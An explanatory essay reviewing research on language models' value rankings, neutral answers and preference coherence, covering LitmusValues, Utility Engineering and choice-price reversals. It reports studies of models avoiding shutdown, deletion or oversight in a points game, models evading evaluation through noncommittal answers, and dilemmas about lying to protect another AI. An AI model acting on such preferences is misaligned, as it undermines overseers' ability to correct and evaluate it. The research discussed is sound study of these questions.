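A model that says it is choosing at random may not be. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models choices between, for example, a male and a female candidate, then swapped the order. They examined pairs in which the model said both times that it was choosing at random. A random chooser would pick the same candidate in half of these pairs. GPT-OSS-120B made the same choice in 82% of pairs on one test and 39% on another, where it seems to have partly followed the position of the options. The researchers identified the claims of randomness by keyword search, which they admit is a fragile method.

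### The exclusion of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Gu and colleagues planned to compare three models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions on average, although the prompts asked for one of two answers. Each question had 11 versions, so Claude gave fewer than two usable answers per question on average, too few to identify a dominant principle. The researchers therefore left Claude out and compared GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude did take sides in the concrete scenarios, and they suspect "a shallow alignment strategy" that lets the model avoid criticism by not committing to principles.

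Claude's absolute deviation would have depended almost entirely on how the researchers treated its neutral answers. Suppose Claude gave nine neutral answers and two in favour of paying people by contribution, then favoured that principle in every concrete scenario. If neutral answers count for neither principle, as they did for the other two models, the general share is 2/11 and the deviation is 0.82. If the researchers drop neutral answers, the general share is 2/2 and the deviation is zero.

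Leaving Claude out was reasonable given this problem, but it restricts the comparison to models that state a principle. A model that gives neutral answers to general questions but chooses firmly in particular cases is hard to predict from those answers, and the averages for the other two models don't reflect that. A developer could also keep a model out of such comparisons by training it to give noncommittal answers.

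There is some evidence that developers have trained models to be neutral. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the principles in a published version of Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses to guide the model's training. One principle favours the response "least likely to imply that you have preferences, feelings, opinions". But many of the general questions leave out facts that matter, so "it depends" may also be the right answer. If Claude, like the rule-follower, has a rule that depends on those facts, it should be able to name them, and changing them should change its choices. If it is only withholding a preference, changing the facts it names may not change its choices.

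### LitmusValues and AIRiskDilemmas

Chiu and colleagues got a full ranking of values from the same Claude model by telling it to name one value from each pair and write nothing else. Their method, LitmusValues, covers 16 values from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's similar Model Spec. The values include truthfulness, privacy, care, justice and creativity.

For stated preferences, the researchers asked about every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. For revealed preferences, they built a set of dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. They started with 1,040 short questions, such as whether the model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed scenarios, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of these scenarios. In one, an AI discovers that another AI is overstating how well an experimental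 drug works, but exposing the overstatement would deprive terminally ill children of their treatment.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each action. If a model reports the truth about the drug, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection and collaboration. Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, combine the results of all the dilemmas, and a value gains more points for beating a highly rated one. Human annotators checked 150 dilemmas and rated the match between actions and values 4.25 out of 5 on average. Most actions support several values, so even with accurate labels, a value can rise in the ranking because it often appears on the same side as another that the model prefers more strongly.

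The stated and revealed rankings had a correlation of −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −0.115 for GPT-4o. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 items have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the negative signs mean little, but the rankings clearly don't match closely. Claude's stated ranking also varied more across the five wordings than its revealed ranking did across five kinds of setting. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement, was 0.550 for the stated ranking and 0.762 for the revealed one. This would make sense if the forced wording had turned many neutral views into arbitrary answers, but the revealed rankings also average over many more scenarios.

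### Three ways to ask

In *Mind the Gap*, Pranav Mahajan and colleagues repeated the LitmusValues comparison in January 2026 with 24 models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Claude models. They kept the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas but changed which answers the models could give. In the *expanded* format, a model could also say that the two options were equal or that "it depends / I cannot decide". The second answer still combines conditional views with uncertainty and possibly with refusal. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies, and the researchers dropped the neutral ones before ranking the values.

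| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the stated questions used the expanded format, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still usually chose an action, while versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model gave neutral answers almost every time.

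With 16 values, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.89, and a correlation of 0.2 has one of roughly −0.33 to 0.63. The result for Llama-3.1-405B alone is therefore weak evidence that the format matters, but the increase across many models is more convincing. Some of that increase may come from the wording, because the expanded questions ask which value should generally take priority, while some of the original LitmusValues questions ask which value matters more to the model.

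Whether more capable models appear more consistent also depends on the answer format. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the rank correlation between capability and agreement between stated and revealed preferences was −0.2 when all questions required a choice, 0.58 when only the stated-preference questions allowed neutral answers, and −0.04 when both kinds did. Only the 0.58 correlation is statistically significant, and the Pearson correlation for the same data is 0.42, which is not significant.

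Mahajan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by steering the models. They put each model's stated ranking of values into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and told it always to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. A few models, including Gemma-3-4B, improved modestly, but many got worse, and the Claude models consistently did. The researchers suggest that a list of values is often too weak to override a model's usual behavior. They cite an earlier study in which steering improved alignment by about 23% with three values and only 4% with six.

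The failure may have other causes. If a model mostly answered "it depends", its answers indicate that it doesn't follow a strict ranking, and much of the order the researchers gave it rests on few answers. Even a model that follows instructions could identify different values in a dilemma than Claude 3.5 Sonnet does.

### Strong preferences or selected comparisons

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise in correlation to the removal of weak comparisons, which leaves the preferences that the model really holds. This explanation is plausible. Each value is compared with 15 others. If a model has a clear preference in three of those comparisons and chooses roughly at random in the other 12, the random choices give the value's total a standard deviation of 1.7 wins, while the three clear preferences can move it by only 1.5 wins from the average. Dropping the random choices would then make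 the ranking more accurate.

Dropping neutral answers can leave few comparisons. The 16 values make 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs, so if 80% of pairs get neutral answers, 24 are left to rank all 16 values, an average of three per value. If those 24 were a random selection, there would be a 38% probability that at least one value appeared in none of them. If the neutral answers are instead scattered across the ten versions of each question (five wordings in two orders), most pairs would keep at least one usable answer.

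The pairs that remain after neutral answers and refusals are dropped are probably not a random selection. Suppose a model chooses between two values only when they are at least ten places apart in its own ranking. That leaves 21 pairs, each with one of the top six values and one of the bottom six. The top six win every time, so the choices contain no information about the order within either group or about the four values in the middle. A researcher who ranks the values in three tied groups would still get a correlation of 0.94 with the model's full ranking. A model's statements and choices can therefore correlate highly even if they agree on little besides which values rank near the top and bottom.

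Dropping neutral answers can also hide disagreement. Suppose two models' stated answers both match their revealed rankings on 90% of the 24 pairs left after filtering. When forced to answer the other 96, one model matches on 50% and the other on 40%. The first has no consistent stated view on those pairs, while the second tends to contradict its revealed rankings. The rank correlations in *Mind the Gap* cannot distinguish these cases. A researcher could do so by asking about each pair with and without a neutral option, then reporting agreement separately for the pairs that would have been dropped.

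Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas made the correlation collapse, though we might expect it to strengthen further if filtering only removed noise. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the collapse to how few choices were left, which seems right for the most neutral models. They excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just below that limit would have only about 30 of its 3,000 dilemmas left. If its revealed ranking correlates at only 0.1 with a repeat of itself, and its stated ranking at 0.8, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.7 × √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.20. Low correlations therefore don't show that these models' stated and revealed values conflict. The Llama models are a fairer test of the filtering explanation because they kept most of their choices.

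Refusals can affect which questions a study includes, as well as which comparisons it makes. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to a European survey and leaves out any question that at least one model refused completely. The omitted questions include the two that people most often declined to answer, one about their place on the left–right scale and one about whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The comparison therefore uses a less contentious set of questions than the full survey.

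Marcuzzi and colleagues tested this more directly by asking the same questions with and without the option "prefer not to answer". They measured each model's lean, the difference between the two sides' shares of its non-neutral answers. On RedditBias, a test based on stereotyped sentences, models chose the neutral option up to 44% of the time. With the option available, the lean on gender increased by at least five percentage points in four of the ten models and fell by that much in none, as we would expect if neutral answers came from weak preferences.

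The results were different on BBQ, which asks about people in situations where the text doesn't give enough information to answer. Models chose the neutral option 80% to 99.7% of the time, and the lean among the remaining answers fell in nine of the ten models. For Qwen3.6-35B, it fell from 34 points to 5. The paper's conclusion that a model's remaining answers closely match its forced ones therefore doesn't hold on BBQ. Since the remaining answers were less one-sided, and some of these few may be mistakes, we can't assume that non-neutral answers reflect strong preferences.

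### Keeping the neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues call the exclusion of neutral answers "a methodological choice that has consequences for our results" and recommend that future work model neutrality explicitly. Statisticians have methods for this because sports and taste tests also produce draws.

The simplest way to handle neutral answers is to count each one as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the use of this method in earlier work on comparing chatbots. Mahajan and colleagues worry that keeping neutral answers would produce too many ties in the ranking. Ties are unavoidable if a model is always neutral, but if 80% of its answers are neutral, each value would still have about 30 decisive answers out of 150, usually enough to give most values different totals.

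Roger Davidson's model from 1970 treats draws as a third outcome. If options i and j have scores s_i and s_j, the probabilities are in the ratio

i wins : j wins : draw = e^(s_i) : e^(s_j) : ν e^((s_i + s_j)/2)

where ν controls how common draws are. With ν = 2, two equal options draw half the time, but if their scores differ by 4, the better one wins 78% of the time and only 21% of comparisons are draws. A draw is therefore evidence that the scores are close. When every pair is compared equally often, as in the stated questions here, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that Davidson's model gives the same ranking as two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss.

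Whether it is safe to drop draws depends on how they arise. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that Davidson's model works like a gate, where the chooser decides whether to answer and then, separately, which way. Dropping the draws then wastes information without distorting the scores. A 1967 model by Rao and Kupper instead assumes a threshold, so that the chooser picks a side only if one option seems better by a large enough margin:

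P(i wins) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + θ e^(s_j))

If the true difference is 1 and θ = 3, the better option wins 47.5% of the time, loses 10.9% and draws 41.5%. Someone who drops the draws will estimate a difference of log(47.5/10.9) ≈ 1.5, which is about 50% too high.

Neither model fits the BBQ results well, since both link draws to closeness, and the language models seem to have declined because of the subject. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds something similar in human judges. When people compare two chatbots, the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predict a draw better than the closeness of the chatbots' ratings. A good model of neutrality may therefore need a term for the question as well as for the options. More elaborate models don't always fit better, though. When *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared ways of handling ties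 between algorithms, Davidson's model did clearly worse than simpler rules.

Where researchers have only forced answers, they can estimate how many are arbitrary. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, noticed that models often refuse to choose or say they are picking at random. Part of their model is a coin-toss share, α:

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

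A 73% share for one option could come from a score difference of 1 with no coin tosses, or from a difference of 2 with 40% of answers decided by coin toss. Distinguishing these takes more than one pair. If 40% of answers are coin tosses, no option should win more than 80% of the time in any pair.

All these methods still give every option a score, which is wrong if some options can't be ranked against each other. A *partial order* leaves such pairs unranked. If a model puts privacy above care and care above creativity, then privacy is above creativity even if the model never compares them directly. If no chain of answers connects two values, they stay unranked. A researcher can then report, for example, that a model ranks 24 of 120 pairs and that its choices agree with the ranking on 90% of those, which is more informative than a single correlation over 16 values.

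This still requires the model to use the neutral option properly. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about other people's preferences, some of which gave too little information to determine an answer. The models often failed to indicate this unless the prompt offered that option. With the option, Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at recognising incomplete partial orders, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began choosing it even when the answer followed from the information given. The high neutrality rates in *Mind the Gap* may partly reflect the same overuse of the neutral option. One check is to include some comparisons with an obvious answer and count how often the model still answers that it depends.

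## Rankings and utility scales fitted to many choices

A *utility scale* assigns numbers to outcomes so that a larger difference between two numbers predicts a more one-sided choice. If a model's answers come from a settled ranking plus some randomness, one set of numbers should predict thousands of choices, including those researchers left out when fitting the scale. This is a more demanding test than comparing two shares of answers. GPT-4o does well on it, but newer models still contradict themselves when someone improves an option slightly or asks for a price instead of a choice.

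### The Thurstonian model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's judgement of the same object varies a little from one occasion to the next. In his model, each outcome x has a utility that follows a normal distribution with mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x. For every choice, each outcome gets a fresh, independent draw, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

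P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, this gives Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.707), or about 0.76. With standard deviations of 3, the same gap gives only 0.59.

The units are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every mean changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all the means and standard deviations.

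The model can fit only some combinations of win rates. Suppose A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time. If all the standard deviations are 1, A's mean is 2 above C's, and A should beat C 92% of the time. Unequal standard deviations can lower that figure, but never below 76%. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no Thurstonian scale fits all three results. The model also cannot produce a cycle in which each outcome beats the next more than half the time, because the outcome with the higher mean is always more likely to win.

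### 500 outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this model to argue that language models have value systems of their own. They wrote 500 outcomes, including a gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and Japanese citizenship for some AIs. Each prompt contained two outcomes and the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and the language model could answer only A or B. They tested 23 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, all of which now have much stronger successors.

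With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers presented 8,965 of them, or 7%, to the model and collected 20 answers for each, ten in each order, at a temperature of 1. They began with random pairs. After each batch, a program refitted the scale and chose new pairs, mainly outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far. The finished scale has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. To test it, the researchers took random pairs not used in the fit and counted those in which the model usually chose the outcome with the higher mean.

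For GPT-4o, the scale was right 92.0% of the time. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, doesn't give a score for random answers, but the version that Mazeika and colleagues later presented at the NeurIPS conference puts it at 50.3%. That version also compares average confidence, the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome. This was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for random answers. Chance alone accounts for the 58.7%, since the more common side of a fair coin averages 58.8% over 20 tosses.

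Cycles became rarer in more capable models and fell below 1% of triples in the largest. The exact rates are uncertain. The later version gives the logarithm of GPT-4o's cycle probability as −1.61, which is 2.5% if the base is 10. But in base 10 the figure for random answers is 33%, and coin tosses should produce cycles in 25% of triples. GPT-4o's answers are still clearly far from random.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, made choices that fitted a utility scale better, with a correlation of 0.76. They also came closer to *expected utility*, where the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its possible results. The correlation between MMLU score and the size of the difference between these two utilities was −0.87.

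Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. But larger models' choices could fit a utility scale better at least partly because those models understand the questions better. A weak model that misreads the outcomes or struggles with the answer format will give inconsistent answers to any question, including questions of fact. The fit would therefore improve with size even if all the models had absorbed similar values from similar training texts and differed only in how well they understood the questions. The researchers also found that utilities became more alike across models as capability grew, and they suggest shared training data as the reason.

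### From utilities to exchange rates

The study's best-known result is that GPT-4o seemed to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues gave the model outcomes with different quantities of each good and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of units, and a and b are constants for that good. If two goods share the same a, then N₁ units of the first are worth N₂ units of the second when

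N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

A small difference in utility can therefore produce a large exchange rate. With a = 0.3, a gap of 0.69 between the two curves makes one life worth ten. If the height of one curve is off by 0.2, the rate changes by a factor of almost two.

The rate is a useful lead, because asking a model outright whether it values one country's citizens above another's may produce a denial. But a curve that fits well across all quantities and countries may still be inaccurate for a particular pair. To find out whether GPT-4o would save one person in Japan over nine in the United States, a researcher should ask that question many times, in both orders and in several wordings.

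### Order, format and belief

Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of being listed first, but it can also make a model that ignores the outcomes look indifferent between them. The first-option picker from the railway example would choose each outcome in a pair in exactly ten of 20 answers. Its fitted utilities would all be equal, even for outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and a kayak. The confidence figure can reveal this behavior, because the first-option picker scores exactly 50%, while a model that chooses at random averages 58.8%.

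Real models show this behaviour for some pairs. When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered A, whichever option that was. Its choice changed when the sum rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to favour B in similar cases. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as a learned strategy for expressing indifference. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders improves the fit of the utility scale for a wide range of models.

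However, averaging over both orders would also improve the fit if one position carried a small fixed bonus, which tips only close choices. A large bonus would hide real preferences. Suppose an option is ahead by 1 on the logistic scale, which gives it a 73% share without any position bias. If being listed first adds 4 to either option, this option wins 99% of the time when listed first and 5% when listed second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference. Publishing the shares for each order separately would let readers see the effect of position.

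To check robustness to other changes in the prompt, the researchers refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, replacing A and B with other labels, or putting the question after a long software-engineering log. The utilities correlated strongly across versions of the prompt, and at more than 0.99 across temperature settings. A single software log is a narrow test of context, and refitting utilities while a model performs other tasks can give different results.

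All these versions were forced choices between two outcomes, so they can't show whether the same scale would fit answers in another format. When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between 12 tasks, from writing a poem to planning a nuclear disaster, the ratings had the same signs in free replies as in forced choices, but often differed in size. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang found only a weak correlation between the value preferences that five small open-weight models showed in short answers and in long ones.

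A scale can reflect beliefs as well as preferences. In the later version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may give little value to the news that "cancer has been cured" if it believes a cure already exists. Two models with the same preferences but different beliefs could therefore have different utilities.

### Improving one option

If someone would rather give a person ten minutes of happiness than save an alligator, they should still choose the happiness when it is more intense. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this kind of inference on 16 model configurations. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, giving a seven-step "ladder".

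MINT, the laboratory behind the study, has published one ladder in full. It runs from "a faint flicker of contentment" at step 1, through the original "A human is happy for ten minutes" at step 4, to the most intense happiness of someone's life at step 7. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. The audit was less strict about whether only one property changed from each step to the next. It found that all six changes between steps met this standard in nine ladders, and the researchers did not exclude another 115 with inconclusive results.

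The models almost always agreed with the order when they compared two steps of the same ladder, choosing the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator. They collected 20 answers per comparison, half in each order, at a temperature of zero. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and alternative, and a curve is monotone if it never falls:

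p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

On average, 59.5% of curves were monotone. Without the one base model, which had no training beyond text prediction, the average was 62.8%. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the chance of choosing human happiness over the alligator fell between steps 3 and 4 and again between steps 6 and 7.

The next table gives the share of monotone curves for the six models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning. It also gives the share with a statistically significant upward trend, according to a test that allows small dips.

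| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

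Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent and that size does not, since GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 in both modes. The comparison of sizes rests mainly on one family of three models. The problem with the conclusion about reasoning is that a flat curve counts as monotone. A model that always picks the first option would produce a flat curve at 50% and get a perfect score. A model that always saves the alligator would also pass, although that could be a sensible preference. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with an upward trend in all six models, so some of the improvement may come from curves that became flat.

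The monotone score can also be too strict. If a model chose the ladder's outcome 98% of the time at every step, and each answer were an independent draw, only about 11% of its curves would be monotone, because one stray answer at a late step is enough to cause a dip. Repeated answers at a temperature of zero vary much less, so the real effect of noise should be smaller. For the base model, the researchers read probabilities directly instead of counting answers, so a fall of a hundredth of a percentage point would count as a failure. Its monotone share of 10.1% is therefore not comparable with those of the other models. MINT cites this share as strong support for the view that base models are a mixture of many personas, but the finer measurement could explain much of the gap between the base model and the others.

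### Dips, cycles and missing preferences

A dip in the curve can be consistent with a simple ranking. Suppose the model chooses step 4 over the alligator 92% of the time and step 5 over the alligator 72% of the time. It usually chooses either step over the alligator, so a ranking with step 5 first, step 4 second and the alligator last still fits. There is a cycle only if the dip falls below 50%, so that the model usually chooses step 4 over the alligator, the alligator over step 5, and step 5 over step 4.

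The Thurstonian model even allows a dip of this size. If the alligator, step 4 and step 5 have means of 0, 1 and 1.2 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 respectively, the formula gives step 4 a 92% chance of beating the alligator and step 5 a 72% chance. But it also predicts that step 5 beats step 4 only 54% of the time, whereas real language models nearly always choose the better step. This mismatch probably comes from the assumption that draws are independent. Two sentences about the same person's happiness share most of their content, so a language model's reading of that content affects both and largely cancels out when it compares them with each other, but not when it compares either one with an alligator.

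There may also be no ranking between a moment of happiness and an animal's life. Someone who can't rank law and music as careers might, if forced to choose, pick law over music at one salary for law, and music over law when law pays more. Since they would also prefer the better-paid law career to the worse-paid one, their choices would look like a cycle, even though their ranking is only incomplete and their definite preferences don't conflict.

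Ajayi and colleagues cite win rates close to 0 or 1 as evidence that models' preferences are not noisy. This is weak evidence at a temperature of zero, where a model that only slightly favours one option gives the same answer every time. Running the comparisons at a temperature of 1 would show which dips involve strong preferences.

They also argue that pure noise would affect all topics equally, whereas monotone shares with reasoning off ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. But those two averages come from only three and four ladders, and the figure for religion from one. Topics could also differ in how close their outcomes are in value to the 30 alternatives.

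The wording of the ladders could also explain some dips. In the happiness ladder, step 4 is the short original sentence, while the steps on either side add detail about how the happiness feels. A model that favours vivid descriptions would choose step 4 less often than step 3. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve fell in two places, and one was between these steps.

The remaining evidence supports a weaker claim than 40% incoherence. Models can identify the better version of an outcome, and the step between versions usually helps predict their choices, but they don't reliably keep that order when each version is compared with something else. Counting the cycles that cross 50% by more than sampling error would show how often this amounts to a contradiction.

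### Trade-offs with no switching point

Another way to look for structure is to make an option steadily worse until the model stops choosing it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) did this with a simple game in *Beyond Mimicry*. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, scores that many points and aims to maximise its score. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, less computing power or more human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time. Eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families answered each prompt 50 times at all 11 intensities.

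As in the token gamble, the researchers fitted a curve to the choices to find the switching point, here the intensity at which the model picks 3 half the time. An intensity of 0 serves as a control, because a model that avoids 3 when there is no penalty is probably reacting to the word "shutdown".

Eight models and six versions make 48 combinations. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of them, and 15 had a switching point within the range. The researchers classed 26 combinations (54.2%) as showing no trade-off. They report coherent trade-offs in 10.4% of combinations (five) in the abstract but 8.3% (four) in the introduction. The abstract's figure is more plausible because the abstract also gives the count as five. The introduction also appears to be wrong in mentioning seven models, which would make only 42 combinations.

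The introduction overstates the result when it describes the 54.2% as having no detectable preference structure "whatsoever". A model that picks 3 every time may be following the instruction to maximise points, and a model that never accepts a risk of deletion would also show no trade-off. Either model would be following a clear rule whose switching point, if it has one, lies outside the tested range. Similarly, the railway's rule-follower would wait every time if tested only with waits of one to five minutes, because its threshold is six.

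So the models without a trade-off should be split into two groups. Those that give the same answer at every intensity have a rule that the game is too narrow to reveal, while those that divide their answers in similar proportions at every intensity are better candidates for having no preference. *Beyond Mimicry* has more troubling evidence in the 45.8% of combinations with unstable transitions, where the choices show neither a steady slope nor a single switch.

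### Prices that don't add up

Some software asks a language model what a person would pay for various items, then fits a utility scale to the answers and uses it to choose on the person's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one scale can fit the answers to two kinds of price question. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models were predicting someone else's preferences, so the results concern how consistent those predictions are, not what the models themselves prefer.

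One question asks for the most that the person would pay for an item. The other presents two items with listed prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If U(x) and U(y) are the items' values in dollars and p and q are their prices, the second answer should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Suppose a model's answers imply that the traveller would pay up to $200 for room x and $240 for room y, and the listed prices are $150 and $210. Room x is $50 below the traveller's limit and room y is $30 below, so y would have to be $20 cheaper to be as good a deal as x. If the model is asked for that price change directly and its answer is that y could cost $10 more, the two kinds of answer disagree by $30.

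Ford and colleagues repeat each question to average out sampling noise, then look for the values that best fit all the answers. In the hotel example, the best fit is $190 for x and $250 for y, which misses each of the three answers by $10. A typical error of $10 can therefore hide a $30 contradiction, because the fit spreads it over several answers, so they also test individual comparisons. One test checks the two kinds of question against each other, as in the example. Another compares a direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through other offers.

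They found large, persistent inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. More repeats would not remove them. But the test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever they buy. That is reasonable for a hotel room but less so for an apartment that takes up a third of someone's income, so the assumption could explain part of the disagreement over apartments. It is less likely to explain disagreements over flights and hotels.

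A model could pass every test for cycles and still fail this one. Its answers might always rank room y above room x and room x above room z, yet give dollar amounts that don't add up. Software can pick the best room from a ranking alone, but it also needs correct dollar amounts to decide whether a better room is worth another $40.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Sometimes even the order of people's preferences depends on whether they set prices or choose. An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are both worth $8 on average. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose the safer gamble in a pair like this but set a higher price on the riskier one. Two years later, they found the same reversal among gamblers in Las Vegas.

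Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 do this too. An experiment with 28 pairs of gambles asked each model in separate sessions which gamble it preferred and what it would sell each one for, ten times per question. Let c be the share of choices for the safer gamble and v the probability that its price is higher, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is the chance that a random choice and a random pair of prices disagree:

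c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

With c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, this is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59. The first term covers the reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, and the second covers the opposite reversal.

At the lowest reasoning settings, the average rate was 48.4%, which proves little alone because a model that answered by coin toss would score 50%. The direction of the disagreements is much stronger evidence, because the human pattern accounted for 38.9 percentage points and the opposite pattern for only 9.5, whereas coin tosses would split them equally. The difference between the two terms is always c − v, so the models chose the safer gamble 29.4 points more often than they priced it higher. With this many answers, the standard error from sampling is only about two points.

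More reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. At the highest settings, the total was 30.7% and the two directions still differed by about 20 points. The models could clearly compare gambles, since they rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was better in every respect. They did so more often when one gamble had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize.

Psychologists' well-known explanation for the human reversal is that people focus on the size of the prize when they set a price, because both are amounts of money, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. The same may be true of models. They may also have learned the pattern from texts about human reversals, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. In the human studies, each person both chose and priced the gambles, while the models answered in separate sessions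 with no memory of their other answers. The results therefore show that a model's typical choices conflict with its typical prices, but a model might be more consistent if it answered both questions in a single session.

### Why a good fit can coexist with contradictions

An invented model shows how little fine detail a good fit requires. Suppose it sorts the 500 outcomes into six groups of equal size, from dreadful to wonderful. It always chooses the outcome from the better group and tosses a coin when both come from the same group. Five-sixths of random pairs come from different groups, and a utility scale will predict these perfectly. It will also be right about half of the rest, so its accuracy is

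5/6 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.917

That is very close to GPT-4o's 92.0%. The invented model's average confidence over 20 answers would be 93%, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4o. Cycles could occur only when all three outcomes came from the same group, which is true of 1/36 of triples, and then only a quarter of the time, so they would affect 0.7% of triples. Two rankings fitted to separate sets of its answers would correlate at about 0.97. The model would look highly coherent by all these measures, even though it has no preference between any two of the 83 or so outcomes in a group.

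GPT-4o probably doesn't work like the invented model. Its utilities for different amounts of the same good follow smooth curves, which suggests that it makes finer distinctions, at least within one kind of outcome. But the headline figures don't rule out the invented model, because most random pairs are easy to rank, such as a gift of a kayak and an asteroid strike. The ladder test concentrates on small differences, so it is bound to find more failures. In the invented model, if several steps of a ladder fall in the same group as the fixed alternative, their win rates will go up and down at random.

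Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people also violate transitivity mostly among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations are rare once researchers allow for noise in the answers. A few cycles among close options are therefore compatible with a real preference structure, in people or in models. To see how fine that structure is, researchers could report accuracy separately for pairs that are close together on the fitted scale. The invented model would score 50% on pairs within a group, even if its overall accuracy were high.

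The reversals between choices and prices need another explanation, because randomness among close options would cause reversals equally often in both directions. Choices and prices can each follow a perfectly consistent ranking, but a different one, just as the railway's switcher has one ranking at the help desk and another in the control room. A scale fitted to the choices might predict every new choice correctly, and collecting more choices of the same kind would never show that the prices follow a different order.

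## Preferences when the task around the question changes

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Filip Trhlik and colleagues tested whether language models rank options differently when the deployment context changes but the choice itself stays the same. Preferences between similar options often changed with the task, but the broad order from the worst outcomes to the best hardly changed. It is less clear how much the models' trade-offs changed, because the study's measure of them is very sensitive to noise.

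### Five writing tasks

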